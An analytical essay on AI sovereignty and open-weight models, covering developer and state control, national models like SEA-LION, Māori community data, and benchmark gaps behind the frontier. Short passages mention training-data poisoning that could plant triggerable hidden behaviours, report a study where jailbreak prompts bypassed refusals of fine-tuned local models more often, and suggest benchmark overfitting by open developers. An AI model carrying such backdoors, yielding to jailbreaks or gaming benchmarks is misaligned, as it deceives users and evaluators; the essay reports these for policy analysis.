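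Even a user who has a model's weights and training code cannot verify that nobody shaped its behaviour by poisoning the training data. Pettit compares freedom to a set of open doors with no doorkeeper who could close, jam or conceal one. Anyone who could later trigger a hidden behaviour would be such a doorkeeper. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* proposes models that outsiders can reconstruct as openly as they can a GPL-licensed compiler, which is much more than open weights offer. None of this shows that developers plant such behaviours, but a republican would still want to know whether anyone could exploit one.

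### The next model

The ministry will eventually want a newer model. Developers generally have no duty to publish their next weights, so they can withhold them at will and with impunity. Their governments may have a similar power. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes access to the most capable models as a privilege that the producing state can withdraw in days. It notes that when an American directive led Anthropic to disable two models in June 2026, users in allied countries had no contractual remedy.

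It is less clear that withholding a model counts as interference. A baker who retires does not interfere with her customers. In Simpson's summary of Pettit, interfering means removing an option or attaching a penalty to one, and a ministry that never had the next model loses no option when the developer withholds it. A defender of the firms can argue that last year's weights were a gift, and that a giver does not become the recipient's master by leaving open whether there will be another.

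This defence fails if the developer uses the prospect of the next model to steer people. If it tells the ministry that countries which remove its defaults on abortion will be the last to receive the new version, it has attached a penalty to a choice the ministry already had. The developer may not even need to say so. An official who softens a local fine-tune to stay on good terms with the developer is behaving much like the slave, and Pettit treats the need to keep the powerful happy as a sign that people are not free.

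Open publication gives countries some protection against a developer's power to withhold its models. A developer can close one ministry's account with an online service, but when it posts weights on the internet, the ministry can download them like everybody else. To punish El Salvador by withholding a model's weights, the developer would have to withhold them from everyone, so the threat is not much use against a single country unless a licence excludes that country.

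If the developer isn't trying to steer anyone, withholding a newer model looks more like what Pettit treats as a general obstacle. Simpson illustrates the distinction with a road-block, which stops you driving to the city centre, and a fuel shortage, which stops you driving anywhere. Pettit worries mainly about road-blocks. An ageing model is closer to the fuel shortage, because it rules out no particular answer but leaves the ministry worse off in everything it uses the model for. A company that owned the only fuel depot and could stop selling whenever it liked would still seem to have power over drivers. But that power matters because people need to drive, and having the latest model is hardly a choice central to a people's life as long as the old one still lets a clinic treat its patients properly.

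In cyber defence the old model may not stay adequate, because attackers get new ones. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a joint British and American government assessment of Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot announced in July 2026. The evaluators set it 41 tasks based on recent flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser. Kimi K3 never achieved the most severe outcome, running code of the attacker's choice, while the most capable closed models did so on an average of 20 tasks. The evaluators had disabled the closed models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would get less out of them. Defenders need much the same skills to find flaws before attackers do. A country that relied on open weights alone could therefore fall behind if a developer kept a better model closed, even if the country's own systems stayed the same. Woodward and Rogoyski call this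 exposure prospective for now, because most successful intrusions still exploit basic security failings.

### Rival suppliers as a check

Taylor accepts Pettit's definition of freedom but thinks republicans have relied too heavily on political remedies such as voting, regulation and unions. He wants to revive a commercial republicanism found in Kant, Alexander Hamilton and, most fully, Adam Smith. Smith observed that a tradesman with a hundred or a thousand customers is somewhat obliged to them all but "not absolutely dependent upon any one of them". Taylor reads this as an account of how markets freed people from feudal dependence.

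Taylor also reworks the drinks cabinet example. He replaces the one friend with a market of people who will keep your key, at various prices and levels of reliability. You need not explain yourself to any of them, because you can dismiss one who is careless and hire another. Your freedom to leave replaces your instructions as the means of controlling whoever holds the key. In an earlier article, *Market Freedom as Antipower* (2013), he argues that competition restrains market power and, in the limit, eradicates it.

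This is a better argument for open weights than the claim that people who stay have consented. Unlike Hirschman's account of exit, it does not depend on whether leaving improves the organisation left behind. A supplier with good rivals has little power to abuse. If the ministry could easily switch to Moonshot's models when Alibaba stopped publishing weights, the clinics would not depend on Alibaba's goodwill. Open weights make switching easier because the ministry can keep the old model working while it tests the new one. There is also some reason to expect rivals. Woodward and Rogoyski recall the claim, in a Google memo leaked in 2023, that the leading AI companies had "no moat", meaning nothing that would stop a competitor from overtaking them. American companies such as Meta pioneered open-weight models, and Chinese companies now lead.

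Smith's tradesman, however, sells to many buyers, while the ministry has only a handful of possible suppliers. The ministry also pays nothing for open weights, so a developer loses no sale when it leaves and has little reason to listen to its complaints. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the cost of staying at the frontier grows by a factor of between 2 and 3.5 every year, which will probably leave fewer suppliers. Widder, West and Whittaker, whom *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* cites, argue that the economics of "open" cloud AI favour the large incumbents.

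Taylor wants public policy to encourage competition and give people the resources to leave, since he does not expect markets to do this on their own. For AI, this would presumably mean public money for testing, moving and retraining models. The states that most need this funding are often too poor to provide it.

Competition may also leave the models' values unchanged. If every supplier trains on much the same web text, the ministry could compare six models and find the same attitude to abortion in all of them. On Pettit's account, nobody would be dominating the ministry, because no supplier could impose that attitude at will. People who object to the uniformity would therefore need grounds other than domination.

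### If suppliers could combine

Rivals can also come to an agreement, and Simpson bases an objection to Pettit's whole theory on that kind of possibility. Suppose a slave has three masters, and any two of them could overpower him together, but none could alone. If one master is eager to interfere and the other two refuse to help, the slave plainly lives as he likes only because those two allow it. If all three are benevolent, two would have to change their minds before he was in danger, but only their own wills hold them back, and he would still be wise to flatter them. Simpson argues that if goodwill does not make a slave free under one master, it cannot do so under three.

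His other example is a Dalit, a man whom the caste system treats as untouchable, drawing water from a village well. Within living memory, upper-caste villagers lynched people for this. Suppose that every villager has since come to reject caste. Together they could still attack him, and only their convictions stop them, so by Pettit's standard they dominate him. By that standard, everyone who lives among other people is dominated, including kings and presidents. Republican freedom would then be impossible, and saying that AI developers dominate their users would tell us very little. The proposed cures would fail too, because the members of a court or an international body could also join forces against the ministry.

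Simpson thinks the most plausible reply is that domination always holds between just two wills. He borrows a test for this from the philosopher Niko Kolodny, who attributes it to republicans without endorsing it. Under the test, one party dominates another if its decision to interfere would succeed while everyone else's intentions stayed the same. If Moonshot alone stopped publishing, the ministry could turn to Alibaba, so Moonshot does not dominate it. If every other publisher had already withdrawn, the same decision would leave the ministry without a new model, so Moonshot would dominate it. The test gives sensible results for suppliers, and it supports Taylor.

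Simpson thinks Pettit cannot rely on this reply, because Pettit needs citizens to be able to act together to resist their government, and citizens with that joint power could also use it against one of their fellow citizens. Lovett and Pettit (2018), in *Preserving Republican Freedom*, argue that this objection fails and that the law can robustly protect individuals even though the people jointly control the state that makes it. Moen (2023), in *Freedom and its unavoidable trade-off*, finds the republican demand for protection too vague for a definite verdict.

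For AI supply, the dispute matters less than it seems, because domination comes in degrees and several independent publishers are harder to unite against a ministry than one. The ministry's protection depends on how many of them can decide separately. Twenty American companies amount to one supplier if a single order from the American government can stop them all, and such an order requires no conspiracy. By Kolodny's test, that government would then dominate a ministry that could choose only American models. A ministry that could also use Chinese models would not be at the mercy of either government alone.

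Simpson concludes that freedom depends partly on civic virtue, so everyone has to rely to some extent on other people's decency. If he is right, critics have to show that a country relies too much on a supplier's goodwill or could avoid relying on it, not just that it does so.

### What would count as a cure

A republican could accept a right of access that someone other than the supplier can enforce. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that smaller states negotiate access guarantees. A contract with court-enforced penalties could make a developer's control over the next model more like the friend's control over the key. The contract would offer less protection against the developer's own government, which might forbid the company to honor it. That government could bind itself by treaty, but a small state has few ways to enforce a treaty against the United States or China.

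Countries could also share control. Woodward and Rogoyski suggest pooling capability within a region, which might let several governments own a model jointly. Pettit holds that each citizen should have an equal share of influence over the state, because anyone with more would dominate the rest. A consortium that applied this principle to its members might struggle to keep a large one that paid most of the bills. Republicans also disagree about how far sharing should go. According to *Free states for free citizens*, Laborde and Ronzoni think that states need international institutions to protect them from one another but should keep control of those institutions, while more cosmopolitan republicans would consider even a world federation. Singh and Sengupta, drawing on the political theorist David Held, suggest that national AI programmes, though perhaps a problematic response, could still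 lead towards global democratic control.

The other cure is a secure capacity to build. Even if the ministry never uses this capacity, it can protect the ministry, just as a master's unused power can make a slave unfree, because a supplier gains little by threatening a ministry that can manage without it. The capacity need not reach the frontier. Woodward and Rogoyski think that smaller states cannot train frontier models at the leaders' pace but can control how they run and deploy models and how they govern their data. A ministry that can retrain the weights it holds, on machines that no outsider can switch off, would meet the republican standard for every service those weights adequately support. For work where models soon become inadequate, as may happen in cyber defence, it would still need an enforceable right to a newer model or a share in controlling it.

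## The view that national models move the problem home

Critics of sovereign AI argue that national models change who sets the values without giving a say to the people who live with them. A ministry that can retrain its own model on its own machines no longer depends on a developer's goodwill, but the people who use the model now depend on the ministry's. If the ministry trains the model to leave out abortion, a woman who is eight weeks pregnant has no more say than she had when a Californian company wrote the rules.

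The word "sovereign" makes it easy to miss the difference between control by a government and control by its citizens. Yew, Creasey and colleagues (2026) note in *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* that sovereignty belonged to the ruler in the absolute monarchies of the sixteenth century, and that the revolutions of the eighteenth century moved it to the people. A government can have sovereign AI in the older sense if it fully controls the chips, data and weights, even if its citizens control none of them.

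The argument from coercion supported the developers, but it counts against the ministry, because the Salvadoran state has police and acts in the name of Salvadorans. So even people who think OpenAI needs no mandate should ask the ministry for one when it decides what a public clinic's model may tell a patient.

### Official doctrine

China's interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require providers to uphold "core socialist values". Chinese firms build the models, but the state limits what the models may generate, and Chinese voters cannot remove the people who set those limits. A user in Shanghai who doubts the Communist Party gains no say over the model's values by switching from ChatGPT to a domestic model.

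Democratic governments also have official doctrines. Yew and colleagues report that GPT-4 described the ownership of Dokdo, a group of islets that South Korea controls, as disputed between South Korea and Japan. This answer conflicted with the South Korean government's position and prompted Korean efforts to build models that reflect the national view of history. Most Koreans probably agree with their government about the islets, so the policy has some mandate. A model could state the Korean position and still tell a pupil that Japan rejects it. If it hid the Japanese claim, the pupil would know less about the world, and it is not obvious that a majority can authorise that.

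Simmons's worry about indoctrination applies most strongly to national models. A government that decides how a popular model answers questions about the government can help produce the public approval it then cites as its mandate.

A government can also make such choices for its citizens without building a model. Yew and colleagues mention xAI's educational programme for its Grok model, announced in late 2025 and run with El Salvador's government and public schools. Pupils there have no obvious way to choose a different supplier.

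### Minorities within the nation

Political theorists met a similar problem in the debate over multiculturalism. When a state lets a cultural minority run its own affairs to protect it from the majority, the group's more powerful members may use this freedom against its women, religious dissenters or sexual minorities. Green (1994), in *Internal Minorities and their Rights*, calls such people internal minorities. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a group's leaders may also exaggerate how far its members agree, because a united front strengthens their case for special treatment. A ministry that wants money for a model of "our values" has a similar motive to exaggerate how far its citizens agree.

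Chandran Kukathas argues that the state should not interfere with such groups as long as their members can leave. He accepts that this means tolerating communities that keep children illiterate or enforce arranged marriages. Feminist critics, especially Okin (2002) in *Mistresses of Their Own Destiny*, object that a right to leave is of little use to someone who cannot realistically exercise it. Zucker (2022), in *Between Intra-Group Vulnerability and Inter-Group Vulnerability*, notes that a woman who leaves can lose her property, custody of her children, and her ties to family and friends. In some places, no wider society is willing to take her in.

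Leaving a national model is much easier. The pregnant woman can ask a foreign chatbot her question and go on living as before, if her government allows it and the chatbot handles her language. Speakers of a language that only the national model handles well are closer to Okin's case.

Will Kymlicka, a leading defender of minority rights, accepts "external protections", which shield a group from outsiders, but rejects "internal restrictions", which the group imposes on its own members. A Salvadoran model that protects Salvadorans from a Californian default looks like an external protection, while a law that blocks every other model would be an internal restriction. But one round of fine-tuning can be both, because it replaces the foreign answer with the ministry's for every user, including those who preferred the foreign one. Kymlicka's feminist critics raise the same objection to self-government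 for Native peoples, which may mean accepting membership rules that discriminate against women.

A group's supposed tradition may also have come from outside. Canada's Indian Act of 1869 took Indian status away from Indigenous women who married men without it. Zucker points out that this was not a long-standing Indigenous practice and that Canada abolished the rule only in 1985. A model trained on official records from the intervening years could easily present the rule as Indigenous custom.

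Some theorists would settle such questions by deliberation within the group, giving special weight to the women concerned. The nearest equivalent for AI would be a public consultation on a national model's values. Zucker doubts that deliberation is enough, because the obstacles that keep a woman from leaving are also likely to keep her from speaking. She cites the Parsis of India, among whom liberal men led a reform of personal law in women's favour without women taking part. She proposes supporting partial exits, so that a woman can withdraw from one practice without leaving her community. A national model could allow something similar by letting users switch off the ministry's rule on one subject without losing the model's abilities in their language.

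### SEA-LION, a model for eleven countries

Singapore makes SEA-LION for Southeast Asia, but most of the people the model is meant for cannot vote in Singapore. In *Opening Remarks by SMS Tan Kiat How At SEA-LION Summit 2025*, a Singaporean minister describes it as one of two national models in a S$70 million programme. Singapore has about six million people, and the minister puts Southeast Asia's population at over 680 million.

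Singapore's government pays for the programme through its National Research Foundation. A*STAR, a state research agency and partner in the programme, says one reason for it is that the region's values and norms differ from those of the Western countries where most large models originate. TechNode Global lists the Economic Development Board and the Infocomm Media Development Authority, which regulates the country's media, among the bodies behind AI Singapore, the model's developer. *SEA-LION* (Ng, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), the original technical paper, lists only Singaporean institutions as affiliations.

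The choice of languages shows why this matters. *SEA-LION-v4.8* (2026), which describes a version released in September, reports heavily weighted instruction data for Burmese, Indonesian, Malay, Tamil and Vietnamese. Tamil is an official language of Singapore, though most of its speakers live in South Asia. Filipino, the national language of more than 110 million people, has no dedicated data in that stage of training. The developers list this as a limitation that future versions should correct. A shortage of good text may be the cause. AI Singapore did include Filipino among the first three languages in a joint data project with Google, announced in 2024, according to Manila Bulletin's *AI Singapore and Google partner to enhance Southeast Asian large language model*.

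Academics across the region help with evaluation in that project, and governments help find uses for the results, according to AI Singapore's *Southeast Asian Languages in One Network Data*. GovInsider's *What Singapore’s SEA-LION teaches us about the makings of local-language AI* describes "culture owners", linguists and native speakers who supply data and judge whether the output represents their culture accurately. As described, none of these roles includes a vote on the model's languages or rules. A native speaker can tell the engineers that a phrase is insulting in Thai, but that doesn't entitle her to decide for other Thais how the model should discuss the monarchy.

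The data may also serve some groups more than others. AI Singapore expected that data about how one community speaks would help the Singapore government and employers engage with that community, for instance over workers' grievances. Employers and workers may want different things from a grievance system.

The safety rules could affect dissenters most directly. *SEA-Guard* (2026) describes a filter designed for the region. Its developers instruct a model to label prompts on a five-step scale from safe to harmful. Safe prompts respect cultural norms, values and traditions, while harmful ones include any that "disrespects/attacks cultural beliefs, identities, or practices". This could protect a religious minority from abuse, but it could also flag a young woman's request for arguments against her family's customs if the labelling model treats criticism as an attack.

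*SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), a test of such filters, includes 1,338 cultural topics that native speakers approved. Their approval should remove foreign misunderstandings, but it cannot show whose view counts when native speakers disagree, as they certainly would about abortion. Singapore and Vietnam allow abortion on request within time limits, while the Philippines forbids it, so there is no single Southeast Asian answer to give the pregnant user.

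AI Singapore can defend itself much as Meta could. It publishes its model and datasets openly, invites others to fine-tune the model, and works with local partners on "offspring models" for languages with fewer resources, so nobody in Manila has to accept its choices. But this is the argument from exit again, and anyone who accepts it for AI Singapore can hardly reject it for Meta. The argument also depends on whether neighbouring countries are able to fine-tune the model, and the International Science Council (2026) warns that Singapore's advanced capabilities create disparities with other Southeast Asian states.

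### Sovereignty as a product

Even a government with a good mandate may hand some decisions back to a foreign firm. Yew and colleagues examined what technology companies publish about sovereign AI, including Nvidia's blog posts from 2019 to December 2025. They argue that companies that sell sovereignty get to define it, usually as something their products can supply.

They draw a comparison with oil. Aramco, then an American company, called its business in Saudi Arabia the "Arabian-American Partnership" and hired historians and political scientists to tell a story of national modernisation. The monarchy encouraged the story because it helped consolidate royal rule. In Iran, the Anglo-Persian Oil Company handled disputes over profits with complicated royalty formulas. These turned a political argument into a technical one and helped the company resist demands for more democratic control of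 oil.

Their claim about data labour bears most directly on who benefits from a national model. Models for neglected languages need people to rank translations and label text. Companies describe the models as a gift to those people's cultures, and Yew and colleagues argue that this language can serve to justify poor working conditions. They cite pay rates at Scale AI, a data-labelling company, of $21.55 an hour for German and $1.43 for Telugu, which tens of millions of people speak in southern India. Scale has also cut off workers in entire countries overnight without explanation.

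They also find a precedent for this in Iran. Nationalists demanded that foreign oil companies employ more Iranians, especially as managers, but did not raise the issue of repressive working conditions. When labour activists tried to form independent unions, the companies and Iran's political elites both treated them as a communist threat. The developer of a national model could likewise employ local people and give the model a local name, while the workers who label its data have no influence over it.

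The pay figures don't show that this has happened. They come from a commercial platform that serves large developers, and they compare workers in very different labour markets. A government that built its own model could pay its labellers properly. Yew and colleagues also concede that the analogy is imperfect, because oil companies came to buy a resource and AI companies come to sell one. But they add that AI companies may collect valuable data from the people who use their systems, and they recommend tracing that data to its eventual uses. They also want governments to distinguish training in one vendor's tools from skills that would still be useful after a change of vendor.

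### Te Hiku Media and community control

Another possibility is to leave the decisions to the community whose language it is. Te Hiku Media, a tribal broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, built a speech recognition system for te reo Māori, the Māori language. According to NVIDIA's *Māori Speech AI Model Helps Preserve and Promote New Zealand Indigenous Language*, the broadcaster began by explaining the project to elders and asking them to record phrases. It then appealed to the public, and in ten days more than 2,500 people signed up to read over 200,000 phrases, producing more than 300 hours of speech. *Future-proofing te reo with data science* (Cleary, 2024) reports that the system is 92 per cent accurate and, citing Time magazine, that it outperformed similar attempts by large technology companies.

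Te Hiku collected the recordings under a Kaitiakitanga licence, named after the Māori word for guardianship. The licence commits Te Hiku to using them only for the benefit of Māori. Te Hiku Media's *Kaitiakitanga License*, a version for one of its transcription tools, leaves guardianship of data with whoever submitted it. Outsiders who want to connect their software to Te Hiku's language tools must sign a binding agreement (Kukutai 2024). They may not use the tools for surveillance or tracking, mine Māori data, or build their own collections of Māori text.

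Te Hiku has a better claim than most to speak for its community. Its chief executive, Peter-Lucas Jones, also chairs the assembly of the Aupōuri tribe, according to National Indigenous Times' *Teaching the machines to speak* (2025), and each speaker chose to contribute. But Te Hiku has no mandate from all Māori, who belong to many tribes, and it went to the elders first, a kind of procedure that worries writers on internal minorities. The stakes are lower than with a chatbot, because a transcription system only writes down what people say and doesn't advise them on matters such as pregnancy.

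Te Taka Keegan, a Māori computer scientist, has kept a Māori voice model from public release while he discusses its guardianship with the Waikato, Maniapoto and Raukawa tribes, according to Telkom University's *Maori text to speech model spurns big techs values* (2026), a repost of an IEEE Spectrum article. He thinks the tribes should be responsible for the model, rather than his university.

Guardianship lacks part of the appeal of open weights, because a Māori critic who wanted to build a rival to Te Hiku's system from the same recordings would presumably need permission.

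Community control has also relied on state money, some of which Māori won by pressing legal claims against their own government. A New Zealand ministry funds Papa Reo, Te Hiku's language platform, according to Indigenous Business Review's *Teaching the machines to speak*. Mahelona (2022), in *Sovereignty for Under Resourced Languages*, credits earlier funding for speech recognition to a claim over radio spectrum under the Treaty of Waitangi, the 1840 agreement between Māori chiefs and the British Crown.

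### The right to decide badly

Defenders of national models can accept much of this criticism and still prefer a government to a firm. Salvadorans can vote against their government, lobby their legislature and challenge a ministry in court, but they have no comparable power over a developer in California. A people that governs itself will make some bad choices, but self-determination would mean little if outsiders could overrule every choice they disliked.

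The political theorist Jeff Spinner-Halev makes a similar case for groups that a state has oppressed. He argues that outsiders can't simply force such a group to stop using its autonomy to discriminate against women, except in cases of serious physical harm. El Salvador's government could invoke the same principle against companies from a much more powerful country. But the exception matters to the pregnant woman, who could die if a model withholds information about a dangerous pregnancy.

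Under this principle, neither Meta nor the French government has a right to correct Salvadoran answers just because it has better ones. But the right to decide badly belongs to a people, so someone still has to show that Salvadorans, and not just the ministry, made the decision. A legislature that openly debated what public clinics' models should say about abortion could claim to have decided for the people, but a contractor who put the rule into a system prompt could not. Elections are a weak check on such details because few people base their vote on a government's chatbot, and they become weaker if the chatbot shapes what voters know. Citizens of China and the United Arab Emirates lack even that check. SEA-LION's users in the Philippines can vote out their own government but have no vote over AI Singapore.

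Governments also can't claim self-determination only for themselves. *Internal Self-determination and Minority Groups*, a chapter on international law, argues that ethnic minorities and indigenous peoples have a right to it within states, though it finds the concept's potential for them mixed. If a ministry invokes self-determination against AI firms in California, a minority with its own language can use the same argument against the ministry.

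The ministry needs a stronger mandate when people have fewer alternatives to its model. If the pregnant woman can ask the ministry's model and then a French one, the ministry has given her an official opinion, as it would in a leaflet. If the ministry blocks foreign models and makes its own the only one in schools and clinics, it has more power over what she can find out than the Californian developer had. It then needs a stronger mandate than the one critics asked of the developer.

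## Are the alternatives good enough to count as a choice?

Even a national model with a perfect mandate will change little if it answers so badly that people go back to ChatGPT. It has to be adequate, but it doesn't have to be the best in the world. The best open-weight models trail the frontier by some months, and most national models trail both by much more.

### How far open weights trail the frontier

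In May 2026 Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimated that the best open-weight model had been four months behind the best closed one, on average, since January. They used the institute's Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks (standard sets of questions or tasks) into one score. For each day, they took the highest-scoring open-weight model and found the last date on which the leading model had not been significantly better. They used a lenient rule that counted an open-weight model as caught up if it scored higher in just 5 per cent of random resamplings of the test results. When they required a strictly higher score, the lag grew to six months. The gap averaged 8 points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart.

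The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* measured only hacking skills. It put GLM-5.2, the Chinese model that Hugging Face used in its emergency, four months behind the frontier on 70 short tasks. The lag was nearly seven months on longer simulated attacks, such as a 32-step intrusion that would take a human expert about 20 hours. The institute had found a lag of six to ten months for most of 2025. It warns that its results don't measure other abilities. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts the later GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on Epoch's index of cyber skills.

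The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests a wider range of abilities. Its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found the model about level overall with GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. CAISI had earlier estimated that another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, was about eight months behind the leading US models, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

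The most recent figures are more favourable, though they depend on the day of measurement. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used an index that puts old and new models on one scale. When Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, they matched a closed model that had been on sale for 64 days. By 3 December, 29 days later, the same weights were 93 days behind, because a downloaded model's lag grows by a day each day. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

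### Where the gap is wider than it looks

Epoch AI gives two reasons why its estimate may be too low. Closed developers do not always release their most capable models, and open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, whose questions or answers are secret. Developers of open-weight models may be tuning them more heavily to public benchmarks.

CAISI's results fit the second reason. On GPQA Diamond, a public set of graduate-level science questions, GLM-5.2 scored 91.4 per cent, between Anthropic's Opus 4.8 (90.9) and GPT-5.5 (95.5). On CAISI's unpublished test, in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7, against 60.7 for Opus 4.8 and 78.0 for GPT-5.5. Its developer, Z.ai, had claimed that it ranked between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 at coding, but on this test CAISI placed it well below the older Opus 4.6.

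In October 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares models, rebuilt its Intelligence Index so that private tests make up 60 per cent of it. The gap between the best closed model and the best open-weight model grew from 3 points to 12, with Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 and Kimi K3.1 Pro at 46. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55 on the previous version (Artificial Analysis, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). The company also changed the kinds of task in the index, so the private tests may not explain the whole drop. Still, a government that chose a model by its public scores could easily overrate it.

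The gap is even wider for anyone without a server room. A village clinic that wants to run a model on its own machine has to choose a smaller one. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and according to the Atlantic Council's *The best AI you can own is Chinese*, a model that large needs well over a terabyte of memory even after heavy compression. New laptops can run models of roughly 120 billion parameters. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which is about that size, scored 140.8 on Epoch's index when it came out in August 2025, while GPT-5, released the same week, scored 150.

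### When being behind stops mattering

A lag matters less once a model can do the job. The analyst firm RedMonk uses the closed models of November 2025 as one marker of "good enough", and thinks open-weight models reached that level by April 2026, or July at the latest. The Japanese news article *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に* (@IT) reports this view and RedMonk's observation that closed models are still faster and make things up less often. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) make a similar point about office work. They write that nobody did economically valuable work with DeepSeek's R1, the open-weight model that drew wide attention in January 2025, but that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks on which Anthropic built its revenue.

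Open-weight models are also cheaper to run at a given level of capability. On tasks that Opus 4.6 and the open-weight GLM-5.2 both always solved, AISI paid $15.17 a task for Opus 4.6 and an estimated $6.12 for GLM-5.2, at the developers' advertised prices.

Some customers have already switched from American models to Chinese ones. OpenRouter is a service that lets companies switch easily between many developers' models. According to figures that RedMonk cites, Chinese models' share of companies' use there rose from 4.5 per cent in early 2025 to 63 per cent in the first week of July 2026. This is good evidence that customers will leave American models when switching is easy. It is weaker evidence about everyone else, since companies that sign up to such a service are the ones most inclined to switch. They also switched to another foreign supplier, so the figure is not evidence of whether Koreans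 prefer a Korean model to ChatGPT, or Thais a Thai one.

### National models are much further behind

CNAS finds that all the national models in its index that governments built from scratch lag far behind the frontier. About two-thirds of them have fewer than 70 billion parameters, at most a fortieth of Kimi K3's total. Parameter counts are a crude measure of quality, partly because many large models use only some of their parameters at a time. One of Alibaba's Qwen3 models, for example, uses 22 billion of its 235 billion. But the gap in size gives a fair idea of the resources involved, and few countries could afford to close it.

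The Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi released Falcon-40B in May 2023, two months after GPT-4 came out. Epoch scores Falcon at 103.5 and GPT-4 at 126, a gap of more than 22 points, nearly three times the average gap between open and closed models in early 2026.

But governments usually say they want a model that knows their language and culture, so general ability may be the wrong test. A local model could know them better even if it is worse at physics. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested this claim at Seoul National University in *Assessing Socio-Cultural Alignment and Technical Safety of Sovereign LLMs*.

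### Local models on home ground

Chae and colleagues compared ten models in six languages: English, French, Chinese, Korean, Thai and Norwegian. Two American models, GPT-4o and Meta's Llama3-8B, were the baseline. The other eight were "sovereign", meaning that domestic organisations had built them, partly with local data, and offered them as national alternatives. This definition doesn't require government backing, and it includes Alibaba's Qwen2 and the models of the French company Mistral.

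For each language, the researchers collected between 100 and 227 multiple-choice questions from sources such as citizenship tests, school exams and civil service exams. One Korean question asks which of four festivals was not a major holiday under the Joseon dynasty. Each model answered every question five times, and the researchers averaged the results. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on questions about each model's home country or region.

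| Questions | Local model | Local model's score | GPT-4o | Llama3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | Qwen2-72B | 85.32 | 81.65 | 45.87 |
| French | Mistral-123B | 95.24 | 98.10 | 81.90 |
| Korean | HyperCLOVA X (Naver) | 71.72 | 87.59 | 37.93 |
| Korean | Exaone3-7.8B (LG) | 44.83 | 87.59 | 37.93 |
| Thai | Typhoon-Llama3-8B | 45.82 | 72.69 | 47.14 |
| Norwegian | Nordic-Llama3-8B | 61.39 | 95.05 | 62.38 |

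Only the Chinese model beat GPT-4o at home. The last two rows are the worst news for the remedy, because Typhoon and Nordic are adaptations of Llama3-8B, made specifically for Thai and the Nordic languages. Neither did any better than its base model. (Both scored slightly lower, but with so few questions the difference comes to three answers at most.)

HyperCLOVA X is a more encouraging case, because serious local training did improve its local knowledge. In Korean, it trailed GPT-4o, the leading American model, by almost 16 points but beat Mistral-123B and Qwen2-72B by more than 14, even though both scored higher overall across the six languages. So if Koreans had lost access to GPT-4o, Naver's model would have been the best of those left.

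Fifteen native speakers, all with a university education, then rated the models' written answers from 1 to 5 without knowing which model had produced them. For questions about etiquette, taboos and customs, they judged how well each answer fitted local norms. GPT-4o scored 4.8 in Korean and HyperCLOVA X 4.3. In Thai, GPT-4o scored 4.0 and Typhoon 3.0, and in Norwegian, GPT-4o scored 5.0 and Nordic 1.8. The raters also read continuations of passages from well-known novels. HyperCLOVA X scored higher than GPT-4o on fit with Korean culture, 4.7 to 4.3, but lower on fluency. Each of the six languages had only two or three raters, and agreement between raters was only fair or moderate. A half-point difference is therefore weak evidence that one model is better, but the Norwegian gap is too large to be explained by chance or taste.

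Chae and colleagues also tested the models with ten harmful requests, on subjects such as crime, hate speech and self-harm, putting each into 75 prompts designed to get round a model's refusals. These prompts worked on Llama3-8B 15.6 per cent of the time, and roughly two to three times as often on Typhoon and Nordic. The developers probably did not intend this. They had retrained the model for another purpose, which weakened its refusals, a side effect that earlier research on fine-tuning had also found. An adapted model can therefore be less safe than the foreign one it replaces, and a health ministry would have to test for that separately.

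The multiple-choice questions only test a model's recall of facts about a country, not what it treats as acceptable there. A model could name every Joseon holiday and still discuss abortion in American terms. The models tested also date from 2024, and base models have improved a great deal since. On Epoch's index, the November 2024 version of GPT-4o scores 129.4, while Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from April 2026, scores 151.6. Even gpt-oss-120b, the one small enough for a laptop, is well ahead of GPT-4o. Someone who adapts a current model for Thailand starts from a far better base than Typhoon's developers had. Whether the result would answer questions about Thailand more accurately is less certain, because in the Seoul study a model's general strength was a poor guide to its local knowledge. Qwen2-72B got 99 per cent of the American questions right and 56 per cent of the Korean ones.

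### Confidential documents in Ticino

Apertus, a national model that Switzerland trained from scratch, performs below the frontier. But the canton of Ticino needed to translate confidential documents, and CNAS reports that the version it fine-tuned for this task translates them better than Meta's Llama Scout.

The comparison with Llama Scout does not show that Apertus can match the best closed models at translation, because Llama Scout is an open-weight model and not among the strongest. CNAS also does not say whether the canton fine-tuned Llama Scout for the same job. If it didn't, Apertus's advantage may have come from the fine-tuning, and another base model with the same fine-tuning might have done just as well.

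But the canton may not have been free to use a closed model anyway. Text sent to an online service is stored on the provider's servers, and a court can order the provider to disclose it. According to the Atlantic Council article, a federal judge in New York ordered OpenAI in January 2026 to give 20 million ChatGPT conversations, with identifying details removed, to news organisations that were suing it. An office that cannot accept that risk has to choose among models it can run itself, and a national model can be the best of those.

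### Which tasks leave a real choice

The alternatives are now good enough for narrow work on text or speech. Translation is the clearest example, and transcription seems to be another. PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier* describes an open Nvidia model that turns calls into text in 40 languages on a single chip. The Atlantic Council article claims that a small open model, fine-tuned on an organisation's own data, will beat a large closed one at that organisation's work. But it offers no measurements, and Typhoon and Nordic show that fine-tuning can achieve very little. A ministry would be wise to test the adapted model against its base before announcing it.

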